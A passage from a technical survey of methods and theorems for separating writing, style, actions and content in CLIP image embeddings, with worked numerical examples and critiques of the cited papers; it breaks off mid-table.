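The last term is a penalty that keeps W close to orthogonal. W has one row for each dimension it keeps, and WWᵀ equals the identity matrix I when the rows are perpendicular and have length 1. Such a matrix selects directions without stretching them. If it kept all 512 dimensions, it could only rotate or reflect the space, and every similarity would stay the same. Any change in what CLIP can match must come almost entirely from the directions that W drops.

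| What is matched | CLIP | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to its label | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Photograph with a string on it to its label | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Picture of a word to the typed word | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Picture of random letters to the typed letters | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |
| Photograph with a word on it to a picture of that word | 98.9 | 99.6 | 9.1 |
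| Photograph with a word on it to the original photograph | 90.0 | 1.2 | 97.8 |

*Matching accuracy in per cent, from Materzyńska and colleagues. The projections keep 64 and 256 dimensions.*

After the spelling projection, CLIP matched more strings correctly, but its accuracy at labeling ImageNet objects was close to the chance rate of 0.1%. The opposite projection separated spelling from objects less completely. CLIP still matched 9.1% of altered photographs to a picture of the right word from 20,258 choices, compared with 0.005% by guessing. With random letters the figure was 2.0%, so some of what remains may be the word's meaning rather than its spelling.

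These are all matching tests, and a linear probe might detect writing that a similarity score misses. In *Dyslexify* (2025), probes on the full final-layer embeddings of CLIP models of several sizes identified the overlaid word with more than 99% accuracy.

To choose the size of the spelling subspace, Materzyńska and colleagues trained W at every multiple of 32 dimensions up to 512, using only the pairs of drawn and typed strings. Accuracy on random letters peaked at 64 dimensions, where it was higher than with the full 512. This peak is best taken as a finding about computer-drawn text, because it does not hold for real lettering. On cropped photographs of words, with 1,000 words to choose from, the full embedding was more accurate (69.4%) than a projection to 128 dimensions (67.7%) or 64 dimensions (64.6%).

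The method failed without the orthogonality penalty. ImageNet accuracy with the "forget to spell" projection dropped to 12.9%, and only 23.5% of photographs with a word on them still matched their originals. When the group used this version to steer an image generator, every picture came out as the same red background. The spelling projection was less affected, losing about 10 points on typed words, but its 64-dimensional version scored only 44.8% on the photographs of real words. Without the penalty, nothing tied W to CLIP's existing geometry, and training on one narrow task distorted that geometry.

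For a practical test, the group collected 180 photographs of 20 objects bearing misleading written labels. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of them, and "forget to spell" raised this to 77.2%, although all the writing in its training images was computer-drawn. However, it lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%.

The projections also changed generated images in the intended direction. The group steered a generator towards 1,000 English words and 1,000 random strings, then ran text-recognition software on the results. The detection rate with the spelling projection was 25.43% higher than with plain CLIP and 54.92% higher than with the "forget to spell" projection. Some letters still appeared with "forget to spell", and text generated with the spelling projection was often misspelled.

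Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, retested the published projection and found a larger loss of accuracy. The average on ten ordinary datasets fell from 61.55% to 49.50%. The loss was under 8 points on ImageNet but over 18 on Stanford Cars, where the task is to tell one model of car from another. This is probably because W was trained on photographs and labels from ImageNet, so the training did little to preserve directions that separate similar cars.

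The protection also varied across image collections. Accuracy rose from 43.27% to 77.78% on the original paper's photographs, but only from 50.00% to 55.45% and from 47.20% to 57.60% on two other collections. Those collections have 89 and 100 categories instead of 19, so classifying their images may depend more on the fine distinctions that the projection damages.

Azuma and Matsui got slightly better protection without splitting the embedding. They trained an artificial word to place before each class name, which leaves the image embeddings untouched. Average accuracy on the three collections was 64.52%, against 63.61% for the projection, and accuracy on ordinary datasets fell by 0.64 points. A spelling subspace is therefore of little use to someone who only wants a defence. It is useful as evidence that a small set of directions in the embedding is enough for reading and carries almost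 nothing that CLIP can use to name objects. It does not show which parts of the encoder do the reading, as *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) points out, and later work has searched for them among the encoder's attention heads.

### Style

Style, unlike writing, cannot be removed from an image, so Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, train on sets of three images: one with the desired content in another style, one with the desired style but other content, and one that combines the desired content and style. They report that training only to reconstruct the images lets content and style information mix, so they add a loss that groups images by content in one half of the representation and by style in the other.

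Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use simple averages instead. They start from 350 content images and 100 style images, and pair each content image with 10 styles at random to get 3,500 stylised images. They then model the CLIP embedding of an image with content c and style s as

z = μ + a_c + b_s + ε

where μ is the mean of all the embeddings, a_c is the effect of the content, b_s is the effect of the style, and ε is whatever the sum misses. The assumption that one vector per factor value is enough is called linear factorisation.

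Each content appears in only a tenth of the styles, so averaging its images doesn't cancel the style effects, as it would if every content appeared in every style. If a teapot happened to get mostly dark styles, the average would count that darkness as part of the teapot's content effect. To correct for this, Le and colleagues alternate between estimating content and style effects. For each content, they subtract the current style effects from its images and average what is left to get a new content effect. Then they do the same for each style, using the new content effects, and repeat.

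The method uses the 128 main directions in which the content effects vary to define the content subspace. It then removes these directions from the style effects and uses the eight main directions of what remains to define the style subspace.

The order of removal matters whenever content and style effects overlap. Suppose content varies along (1, 0) and style along (0.6, 0.8). The style direction has 36% of its squared length along the content direction. Removing content first leaves (0, 0.8) for style, and the shared part counts as content. With the same images, removing style first would leave (0.64, −0.48) for content, and the shared part would count as style. Le and colleagues remove content first to keep objects in a style reference out of the generated picture.

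The test of separation was how well the embeddings retrieved other images with the same style or the same content. Removing the 128 content directions raised the top-ten retrieval score for style from 8.86% to 21.13% and lowered the score for content from about 41.5% to 9.25%. The shift is large, but some content can still be read from the embeddings, and style retrieval is still poor.

The scores were the same whether the style subspace had 8, 16 or 32 dimensions, and Le and colleagues infer that the first few directions already capture the main differences in style. But they compute the cleaned style embedding by subtracting the content part from the original embedding, without using the style subspace, so the subspace's size may have had no way to affect the scores.

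The image-generation results roughly show how much style the content subspace holds. Removing the whole content component cut the style-similarity score from 53.0 to 26.8. It also cut the leakage score, which measures how far a picture drifts towards the structure of the style reference, from 34.1 to 17.6. The group compromised by removing 60% of the component, which would not have been necessary if the subspace held only content. This gave scores of 21.6 for leakage and 34.9 for style similarity.

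Other measurements cast doubt on the additive model. If a style added a vector, the same edit would move every embedding in the same direction. Lee, Kang and Ahn (2026) tested this in *StyleComposer* with five generated scenes. They rotated the hues of each scene in 23 steps and separately regenerated it in 12 textures, including origami and stained glass. For each type of edit, they averaged the directions in which a scene's embedding moved, then compared these averages across scenes. The mean cosine was 0.24 for colour and 0.37 for texture, where 1 would mean that the direction is the same for every scene. If each scene's direction consists of a part shared by all scenes and a part unrelated to the others, the shared part accounts for 24% of the squared length for colour and 37% for texture.

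The colour figure probably understates how much the scenes have in common. Rotating hues by 120 degrees turns red into green and green into blue, so the same rotation changes colours differently in scenes with different palettes. The texture edits are easier to compare, but most of the movement still depended on the scene. Five scenes are a small sample, but the result suggests that a fixed style vector will suit some pictures much better than others.

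Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *StyleDecoupler*, avoid fixed vectors and estimate the content of each picture separately. For this they use DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images alone by giving similar embeddings to heavily altered versions of the same picture. They expect this training to suppress style and leave content. After further training to bring DINOv2 into line with CLIP's embedding space, they build two vectors for each image. The style vector s combines the CLIP image embedding with the text embedding of a style description written by GPT-4o, an AI model that can describe images. The content vector c combines the DINOv2 embedding with the text embedding of a content description. With both rescaled to length 1, the cleaned style vector is

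s − α(s·c)c, where α = 1 − s·c

before a final rescaling. (If s·c is positive, as in the usual case, α lies between 0 and 1.)

This removes much less than a full projection. If s·c is 0.8, then α is 0.2, and the step subtracts 0.16 and leaves 0.64. In general (s·c)² remains, so the images whose style and content are most entangled lose the smallest share of their content. Jia and colleagues chose this to preserve real links between a style and its subjects. The method also removes only one direction, which differs from image to image, so it gives no common style subspace to name or inspect.

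On WikiArt, a collection of paintings, the first result was a correct match for 63.6% of queries, up from 58.4% with CLIP alone. On WeART, a collection of 280,000 artworks that the group assembled, the figure rose from 66.8% to 70.3%. Most of the WikiArt gain came with the text descriptions, which gave 62.1% without DINOv2. Using DINOv2 without the extra training lowered the full method's accuracy to 55.3%.

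DINOv2 alone found a correct match for 40.0% of the WikiArt queries, which casts doubt on the idea that it represents only content. Either it retains a good deal of style, or content helps in finding matches on this test, perhaps because painters return to the same subjects. In both cases, better retrieval is weak evidence of a purer style vector. Jia and colleagues report no test of how much content can still be read from the cleaned vector, so their separation of style from content is harder to judge than that of Le and colleagues.

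### Actions

Style is visible in every picture, but a picture may not show which action is taking place. A photograph of a hand on a half-open door could show someone opening or closing it. *STAIR Actions* (2018), a collection of home videos, includes similar pairs of actions, such as sitting down and standing up. An embedding is computed from the image alone, so two actions that produce the same image produce the same embedding, and no projection can distinguish them, whatever image pairs a researcher trains it on.

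In *Chirality in Action*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) measured how much frame order matters by training linear classifiers to distinguish opposite actions in videos, using CLIP embeddings of 16 frames from each video. On clips from Something-Something v2, averaging the embeddings gave 53.5% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Joining them end to end, in order, gave 71.6%. Averaging discards the order of the frames, but the joined vector is also 16 times as long, which gives the classifier more features to use.

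Some single frames do help identify an action. In a similar test with DINOv2, frames from the beginning or end of a clip gave useful clues, though they did much worse than the full sequence. A closed door at the end, for example, suggests that someone closed it. Many actions, such as riding a bicycle, can be recognized from one photograph. The limit applies to actions defined by the direction of change.

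In *RoboAct-CLIP*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) learn actions from video. They used a language model to select robot and human demonstrations that contain only one action, which left 199,797 videos covering 52 actions. A frozen CLIP encoder embeds 16 frames from each video, and the method subtracts each embedding from the next. This cancels out anything that stays the same, such as the kitchen behind the robot, to the extent that embeddings are additive. Another network processes the sequence of differences and combines the result with the first and last frames, which brings back some of the static scene.

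Three small networks then turn this combined vector into separate vectors for the subject, the action and the object. Training discourages similarity between the three vectors, although the printed formula has the opposite sign, presumably by mistake. Dissimilar vectors can still carry the same information. For example, if the action network encoded "drawer" in one coordinate and the object network encoded it in another, their vectors could be perpendicular even though both revealed the drawer.

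A recombination loss addresses this more directly. It combines stored vectors from different videos, such as those for "robot", "open" and "drawer", and trains the combination to match the corresponding sentence. If an action vector still contained the object from its original video, the combination would be harder to match.

In a simulated kitchen, a robot controller using these embeddings completed 76.5% of its attempts at four tasks, compared with 51.0% for one using ordinary CLIP. Success fell to 70.0% without the separate branches and to 66.0% without the network for frame differences. These effects varied by task. The controller put cream cheese in a bowl in 56% of attempts with or without the branches, and in 70% without the difference network.

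The branches thus seem useful on average, but the 6.5-point gain could also come from the extra layers and training losses added with them. Zhang and colleagues do not test whether a probe can recover the object from the action vector. Their experiment supports the usefulness of the whole design but provides little evidence about whether the action branch contains only the action.

### How the pairs define the factor

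With paired training, a researcher can study a factor that no single word class describes, and can check the result on images. But only the examples define "style" or "action", so the learned projection also captures whatever always changes together with the intended factor.

In *SCAdapter*, Trinh, Doi and Osanai (2025) deliberately treat colour and season as part of style. They convert pictures into 15 styles, including winter, autumn and dusk as well as cubism and anime, and train a content extractor on the results. They remove colour from the images before extracting content, and define style as the CLIP embedding minus the extracted content. Under this definition, snow on a roof can count as style, and so can the difference between a ripe tomato and a green one. This is useful for turning a summer photograph into a winter one, but would be a mistake when sorting photographs by what they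 show.

Some of the style names that Le and colleagues used also suggest content, such as "Hawaiian sunset painting style" and "professional food photography style". If the generator adds a sunset to every picture in the Hawaiian style, the sunset will remain after averaging over the few dozen contents paired with that style, and it will become part of the style effect. Removing the content subspace helps only if the content images happen to vary in the same direction.

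Action data have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues' videos cover 52 actions in 143 tasks, fewer than three tasks per action on average. If pouring nearly always involves a cup, the training data contain few examples that help separate the action from the object.

The pictures generated in the writing experiment may show the same effect. Materzyńska and colleagues trained on lower-case Latin strings. Pictures made with the "forget to spell" projection still contained text-like patterns, which looked more like Asian scripts than Latin letters. No training pair had marked such shapes as writing, so nothing in training taught the projection to remove them.

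Leaving out part of the training data can reveal some of these dependencies. Le and colleagues recomputed their subspaces without one family of styles, then used that family to generate images. The style score only changed from 43.2 to 43.3, and leakage also hardly changed, so the method did not need to have seen that family. The test cannot detect a flaw that all the pairs share, such as a generator that alters objects whenever it changes the style. Detecting such a flaw would require pairs from another source, such as photographs and paintings of the same scene made by people.

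## Mathematical results on when a clean split is possible

All the methods described so far use information beyond the embeddings, such as word classes, image pairs or style labels. Mathematical results explain why this information is needed and how much each kind can determine about the split. The proofs concern idealised models rather than CLIP as OpenAI trained it, so their conclusions are guaranteed to hold for CLIP only if it meets their assumptions.

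### What unlabelled data leave open

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) consider independent factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that produce an observation x, such as an image. The researcher sees only the observations. The theorem states that if there are at least two factors, there are infinitely many ways to recode them as new variables ẑ = f(z) without losing information, so that ẑ has exactly the same distribution as z but every new variable depends on every old one. Both sets of variables account for the images equally well. A representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other, and researchers can't tell from the images which set is right.

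Suppose images vary in an object's size and brightness, and both factors are independent and standard normal. Then (size + brightness)/√2 and (size − brightness)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A method that recovers this sum and difference fits the images as well as one that recovers size and brightness. The same argument applies to other continuous distributions, because one can convert each factor to a normal one, rotate the pair, and convert back.

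More data would not help, since the theorem holds even with infinitely many observations, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out. The theorem assumes independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also does not rule out that real images have structure that leads certain methods to the right answer. To test this, the group trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven simple image datasets. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the group found no way to identify the good models without labels.

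The theorem applies to any search for factors in a large set of unlabelled embeddings, though not to CLIP itself, because CLIP learns from captions. PCA will always return some axes, because it selects directions with high variance. Treating those axes as the factors requires a further assumption.

### Recovering a block from pairs

Paired data removes part of the ambiguity. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises results by von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), Daunhawer and colleagues (2023) and others. Each observation depends on content c and style s, and the members of a pair share their content but can differ in style. If an encoder learns to give both members the same output, that output can't depend on anything that varies freely within pairs, so it excludes the style. Training must also keep the outputs informative,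 because an encoder that gave every image the same output would match within pairs too. CLIP's loss does this by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Under fairly mild conditions, the encoder provably recovers the content. Some of the papers show that the style can also be recovered, assuming it is statistically independent of the content.

"Content" here means whatever the members of a pair share. When Materzyńska and colleagues paired photographs with copies that had words drawn on them, the shared part was everything except the writing. When a photograph is paired with its caption, the shared part is everything the caption describes, which may include colours and artistic style as well as objects. At best, training on captions would separate what captions mention from what they leave out, but it would not separate objects from style within the part they mention. Real captions complicate this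 further because they mention colour for some images and not others, while the theory assumes a fixed boundary between content and style.

These results also guarantee only that the encoder recovers the content as a block, up to an invertible transformation. If the content consists of size and brightness, the encoder may return their sum and difference. These outputs preserve all the content and contain no style, but neither corresponds to a single property.

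### How imperfect right angles cause leakage

Timilsina and colleagues' own theorem covers a harder case, in which the data come in separate, unpaired collections, such as pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals. They assume that the collections have the same distribution of content but sufficiently different styles. They also assume that small changes in content and small changes in style move the image in perpendicular directions. If a generator reproduces each collection and also has this perpendicularity property, its content and style blocks match the true ones, again up to invertible transformations.

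They then relax the assumption. If every content direction is at least 90° − ξ from every style direction, the learned content stays clean, but the learned style may change with the content. The rate of this change is at most

sin ξ · ‖J_c‖ / σ_min

where ‖J_c‖ is the largest effect that a small change in content has on the image, and σ_min is the smallest effect that a small change in the learned style has. The bound is zero if the angle is exactly 90°.

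A two-dimensional example shows where the leak comes from. Let x = c(1, 0) + s(0.6, 0.8), so that the content direction and the style direction are about 53° apart and sin ξ is 0.6. The learned model has to use perpendicular directions. It keeps the true style direction, (0.6, 0.8), and assigns the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6), to content. Measuring x along these directions gives

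- learned content = 0.8c
- learned style = s + 0.6c

The first depends only on the true content, but the second changes by 0.6 for each unit of content, which equals the bound. Removing content first, as Le and colleagues did, would put the leak in the content instead.

The leak in this example comes from requiring the two parts to be perpendicular. Someone who knew both directions could recover c as x·(1, −0.75) and s as x·(0, 1.25), without leakage. Factors whose directions are not perpendicular can therefore still be separated, though not with an orthogonal projection and its complement.

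In an experiment with animal faces, pose was treated as content and breed as style. Without the training term that encourages right angles, a generator that was supposed to change only the pose produced a tiger in one picture and a leopard in another. This supports using the constraint in image generators. The theorem concerns angles between changes in the generated image, so it does not estimate the angles between factors in CLIP's embedding space.

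### Symmetries and sums

In the algebraic definition of disentanglement, introduced by Higgins and colleagues (2018), a factor is something that can be changed without changing the others. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, connect this definition to sums of vectors. In one of their examples, the factors are weather (rainy or sunny) and time (morning or evening), which gives four combinations, each with its own embedding. Swapping "rainy" and "sunny" in every combination rearranges the four embeddings. The representation is disentangled if the embedding space divides into a weather part and a time part, a linear transformation that acts only on the weather part can make this swap, and one that acts only on the time part can swap "morning" and "evening".

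It follows that each embedding is a sum. The weather swap does not touch the time part, so a rainy morning and a sunny morning must have the same time part. The time part therefore depends only on the time, and the weather part only on the weather. Adding them gives

u(weather, time) = u₀ + u_weather + u_time

where u₀ is the average of all four embeddings. This is linear factorisation. The converse also holds if the factor vectors span as many dimensions as their number allows. Without this condition, the weather and time vectors could point the same way. A rainy evening and a sunny morning could then have the same embedding, and no transformation could change the weather alone.

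The embeddings of all 200 combinations of ten colours and twenty shapes could span 200 dimensions, but they span at most 1 + 9 + 19 = 29 if they factorise. Real embeddings won't factorise exactly, but averaging gives the closest factorised approximation. The vector for "red" is the average embedding of all the red combinations minus u₀. Its meaning is relative to the other colours on the list, because the colour vectors must add up to zero. Factorisation doesn't require the parts to be perpendicular.

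Trager and colleagues also give factorisation a probabilistic meaning for CLIP's text embeddings. CLIP scores a caption against an image by the dot product of their embeddings, and the exponential in its loss turns sums of scores into products of probabilities. If the image embeddings span the whole space, the text embeddings therefore factorise if and only if the factors are independent given any image under the model's probabilities. This is plausible for a picture of a single object, since its colour can be judged without first identifying its shape.

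It fails for a picture of a red cube beside a blue sphere. There, a caption that begins with "red" should continue with "cube". If the embeddings of the four possible captions factorise, then for every image

score(red cube) + score(blue sphere) = score(red sphere) + score(blue cube)

because both sides contain the same colour and shape vectors. The two correct captions therefore can't both score higher than the two wrong ones. This is a problem of binding, that is, of representing which properties belong to which object. A vector for "red" that works with every shape makes colour easy to read and to change, but the price is that the sum does not record what is red.

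### What it takes to generalise to new combinations

The results so far leave open why a trained model should factorise at all. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, derive factorisation from the ability to handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. They take a fixed encoder and train a linear classifier, or readout, for each factor on some of the possible combinations. They require three things:

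- Divisibility: every combination of factor values has a region of the embedding space that the readouts assign to it.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any permitted subset of the combinations classify all the combinations correctly.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every image.

The theorem covers k factors with two values each, which makes 2ᵏ combinations. The permitted subsets can be all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half, or they can be much smaller, with one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single factor. If the three requirements hold exactly and the readouts are trained by gradient descent with a cross-entropy loss, the embeddings must factorise linearly, and the vectors that change different factors must be perpendicular.

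With two factors, the proof can be drawn in a plane. Suppose the factors are colour (red or blue) and shape (cube or sphere), which gives four points, one for each combination. Both kinds of permitted subset then consist of any three of the four points.

1. When a straight line can separate the classes, this kind of training converges towards the line with the widest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest point of each class.
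2. If the blue sphere is missing, the blue cube is the only blue example, so it must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. Each of the four points is the only example of its colour in one of the subsets. Stability requires the same line every time, so all four points are equally far from it. The two red points therefore lie on one line parallel to the boundary, and the two blue points on another.
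3. The same argument for shape gives a second pair of parallel lines. The four points are the corners of a parallelogram, so turning red into blue adds the same vector to a cube as to a sphere. This is linear factorisation.
4. The widest margin lies across the shortest link between the classes. When the blue cube is the only blue example, the perpendicular from it to the red line must land between the two red points. When the red cube is the only red example, the perpendicular from it must land between the two blue points. In a slanted parallelogram, one of these perpendiculars would miss. Both can land correctly only if the corners are right angles, so the parallelogram is a rectangle.

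If the red cube is at (0, 0), the blue cube at (2, 0), the red sphere at (1.5, 1) and the blue sphere at (3.5, 1), the points factorise but are slanted, meaning the colour and shape vectors are not perpendicular. Training without the red sphere puts the colour boundary at x = 1, so the readout classifies the red sphere as blue. The line x − 1.5y = 1 would classify all four points correctly, but this training doesn't produce it. With a smaller slant, such as spheres at (0.2, 1) and (2.2, 1), all predictions are correct, but the colour boundary still moves depending on which point is missing, which violates stability.

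Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. In the same setting, linear factorisation with perpendicular factors guarantees that the readouts transfer and stay the same.

Divisibility alone requires at least k dimensions for k two-valued factors. Each factor needs a flat boundary, and the boundaries must divide the space into at least 2ᵏ regions, one for each combination of values. Two cuts divide a line into only three pieces, too few for the four combinations of two factors. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three factors. In general, k flat boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,d) regions, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k boundaries. This total reaches 2ᵏ only if d is at least k.

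A 512-dimensional embedding can therefore support at most 512 factors that combine freely. This bound doesn't depend on how many values each factor takes, since twenty shades of grey could occupy twenty successive intervals along one line. It also doesn't limit the number of concepts in an embedding if many of their combinations never need to be distinguished.

The theorem is best read as describing an ideal that a very reliable model might approach. CLIP doesn't meet its conditions exactly. It fails on some unusual combinations, and Uselis and colleagues found only partial factorisation in trained models. Their proof covers factors with two values, and they treat the version for more values as a natural extension. The proof also assumes that the readouts are retrained many times on a fixed encoder, whereas CLIP's encoders learn together, once, from a single dataset. The stability requirement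 is an idealisation too. Without it, as in the example above with a small slant, a model could classify everything correctly even if its factors weren't perpendicular.

The large noun and adjective subspaces that Oldfield and colleagues used for most of their generated images have to overlap, so they can't be the perpendicular factor spaces the theorem describes, even if CLIP has such spaces.

### Whether one cosine space can represent everything

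In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue for a much broader limit. They consider any model that turns each image and each text into one vector of length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity. They set four conditions on such a model's space, covering objects, the binding of attributes to objects, spatial location and relations, and negation. They conclude that a space that meets the first can't meet any of the others, however good the encoders are.

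The argument begins with a picture of two objects, such as a car and a ball. Its embedding should be close to the embeddings of both objects and far from those of all others. Kang and colleagues maximise the sum of the first two similarities minus the sum of the rest, and find that the best position is the rescaled sum of the car and ball vectors. They then assume that an attribute moves an object's embedding a little towards the attribute's text embedding, and that it moves both objects by the same amount. A red car with a black ball then lies in the direction

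(1 − δ)(car + ball) + p·red + q·black

where δ, p and q are numbers that set the size of each part. A black car with a red ball has exactly the same sum, so the space can't distinguish the two scenes.

The conclusion follows for embeddings built this way, but the conditions do not require a model to build them this way. The condition on objects requires only that the names of objects in the picture score higher than the names of absent ones, and the rescaled sum is one of many positions that satisfy it. Let m be the rescaled sum, including the attributes, and let e be a unit vector perpendicular to all the object and attribute vectors. Suppose the first scene is at m + 0.1e and the second at m − 0.1e, with both rescaled to length 1. The object names keep the same order for both scenes, but the cosine between the scenes is now 0.98. If the full captions have the same positions as their scenes,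 the correct caption scores 0.02 higher than the other, which at CLIP's temperature of 0.01 gives odds of about 7 to 1.

Kang and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. In a simulation, they add random noise to the attribute shifts and find that the cosine between the two scenes is still approximately 1. But their condition requires only a cosine below 1, and a small difference can be enough to rank captions.

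The proofs for relations and negation have the same weakness. For relations, Kang and colleagues compare an image with two others, one with an object in the same location and one with the same relation between the objects. Each image's embedding adds the embeddings of texts that fit the image and subtracts those of texts that don't. The subtraction makes the relational parts of the other two images' embeddings exact opposites, so the first image's embedding can't be close to both. It could be close to both if the texts that don't fit were left out instead of subtracted.

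For negation, the same kind of optimisation places "not chair" directly opposite "chair". "Not chair" and "not penguin" are then no more similar than "chair" and "penguin", although many photographs contain neither object. One could instead reserve a direction n for negation and place "not chair" at 0.8n − 0.6·chair. If the object vectors are perpendicular to n and to one another, the similarity between "not chair" and "chair" is −0.6, and between "not chair" and "not penguin" it is 0.64. This arrangement meets all three of Kang and colleagues' requirements for negation.

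These constructions show that the conditions, as printed, can all hold at once. They don't show that CLIP's training would find such an arrangement, or that one space would have room for every scene people might describe. The argument still supports a narrower point about sums. If "red" contributes the same vector whatever it describes, adding up the parts loses the binding between colours and objects. A model could avoid this by representing "colour of the cube" and "colour of the sphere" as separate factors, but then it would have no single colour part for people to inspect.

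Kang and colleagues' experiments fit this narrower reading. They kept CLIP's encoders frozen, compared every image patch with every word fragment, and trained a small network to score the resulting grid. On a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%, this raised accuracy from 30.5% to 62.6%. A small network trained on the ordinary pairs of embeddings scored 25.4%. These results suggest that spatial information is hard to use from the single vectors. They are weaker evidence that the information is absent, because another type of small network scored only 29.4% even with the full grid. Uselis and colleagues also cite work that found binding within a single modality in CLIP, which would be impossible if swapped scenes had identical embeddings.

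### Why a clean subspace does not have meaningful axes

Suppose that a researcher has found a subspace that carries only style. To describe it, the researcher needs a set of axes, which are the columns of the matrix W in the projection P = WWᵀ. Any rotation R of the axes within the subspace gives a new matrix WR, and

(WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The projection is exactly the same. So are all similarities computed after it, the accuracy of a linear probe that can use any direction in the subspace, and any image generated from the projected embedding. None of these tests can favour one set of axes over another.

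If the style subspace has two dimensions, one set of axes might correspond to warmth of colour and roughness of brushwork. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one axis that runs from cold and smooth to warm and rough, and another that runs from cold and rough to warm and smooth. Both sets describe the same cleanly separated subspace, but only the first has axes with simple names. The theorems on block recovery also allow invertible transformations that bend the axes.

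Methods based on eigenvectors, such as PCA and the part-of-speech method, return particular axes ranked by eigenvalue, but the ranking reflects variation in the data. If warmth and roughness have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, PCA's first axis is the mixture "warm and rough", with three times the variance of the second. People might be able to name that axis, but the name would describe how the two properties occur together in this collection of pictures, and another collection might give a different axis.

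The freedom to rotate disappears when a subspace has only one dimension. In the theorem of Uselis and colleagues, each factor has two values, so a single vector leads from one to the other and only its sign is arbitrary. For factors with more values, the sums that Trager and colleagues describe give each labelled value its own vector, such as one for "watercolour" relative to the other styles on the list. In both cases, the meaning comes from labelling the individual values, not from separating the subspace. A researcher who wanted to call one axis of a style subspace "brushwork" would need evidence about that axis, such as pictures that differ only in brushwork.

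## Controlled image sets in which every factor is known

The theorems about sums and right angles describe ideal embeddings. To test how closely real embeddings match this ideal, researchers need images in which they know the value of every factor, and they usually make these images with rendering software. With ten colours and twenty shapes, for example, they render all 200 combinations and embed each image. The software sets each image's colour, so researchers don't have to rely on a word list or a style label to define that factor.

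A complete grid also makes it easy to estimate a factor's vectors by averaging. As before, the vector for "red" is the average embedding of all the red pictures minus the average embedding of the whole grid. Ten colours and twenty shapes give 30 such vectors, and adding a picture's colour and shape vectors to the overall average predicts its embedding. The prediction error measures how far the embeddings depart from linear factorisation.

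*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) notes that simple averages work only if the grid is complete. When combinations are missing, researchers can solve for all the vectors at once by least squares, which finds the set with the smallest total squared error.

Trager and colleagues tested averaged caption embeddings on MIT-States, a collection of photographs labelled with an attribute and an object. Averaging replaces the embeddings of the 28,175 possible pairs with 360 vectors, one for each attribute and each object. A pair's score is then the sum of its attribute and object scores, so the best attribute and the best object can be chosen separately. CLIP picked the right pair for 11.5% of the images with the averages, compared with 7.7% with the original captions. On a collection of shoes, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Captions that named only the attribute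 or only the object did worse than the averages on both collections (10.0% and 8.4%). The best vector for an attribute is therefore not the embedding of its name, which is a mild reason for caution about subspaces computed from single words.

Averaging can also remove an unwanted factor. When CLIP sorted celebrity portraits into blond and dark hair, its accuracy for the worst combination of hair colour and gender was 14.9 points below its overall accuracy. Trager and colleagues averaged the caption embeddings over both genders, which cut the gap to 1.6 points but lowered overall accuracy from 87.6% to 85.5%. An earlier method that used a projection to remove gender from the captions left a gap of 15.9 points. On photographs of land birds and water birds with misleading backgrounds, averaging reduced the gap from 39.1 to 23.3 points and projection reduced it to 25.0.

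### Two colours and two shapes

Suppose that embeddings have two dimensions, that the overall average is at the origin, and that four pictures have these embeddings:

- red cube: (3, 2)
- red sphere: (3, −2)
- blue cube: (−3, 0)
- blue sphere: (−3, 0)

Averaging gives (3, 0) for red, (−3, 0) for blue, (0, 1) for cube and (0, −1) for sphere. The sums predict (3, 1) for the red cube, (3, −1) for the red sphere, (−3, 1) for the blue cube and (−3, −1) for the blue sphere, and each prediction is off by exactly 1.

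The usual summary of such errors is R squared, the share of the variation that the sums explain:

R² = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where z is a real embedding, ẑ is its prediction and z̄ is the overall average. The squared errors add up to 4. The squared distances from the average are 13, 13, 9 and 9, which add up to 44. R² is therefore 1 − 4/44, or 0.91.

The blue cube and the blue sphere have the same embedding, so nobody could tell them apart, despite the high R². Colour supplies 36 of the 44 units of variation, which hides the failure to distinguish shapes. Whitening removes colour's advantage by rescaling the space so that every direction has the same variance. The sums explain all of the variation along the first axis and half of it along the second, so the whitened R² is the average of the two, 0.75. Uselis and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the embeddings contain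 no information about the second factor. R² is 0.99 before whitening and 0.56 after it.

Even an R² of 0.75 is unimpressive for a grid this small. If the four embeddings were random points, the sums would still explain two thirds of the variation on average, because two free factor vectors are fitted to only three independent differences. For ten colours and twenty shapes, the expected share is (9 + 19)/199, or 0.14. An R² is therefore hard to interpret without the grid size and a baseline.

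### How far trained encoders factorise

Uselis and colleagues, who proved that reliable generalisation requires perpendicular factors, also measured more than two dozen trained encoders. Besides CLIP, they included SigLIP, a similar family of image and text encoders, and the DINO family, which learns from images alone. They used three main image sets:

| Image set | What it shows | Factors | Images |
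|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Flat shapes of varying colour, size, angle and position | 6 | 180,000 |
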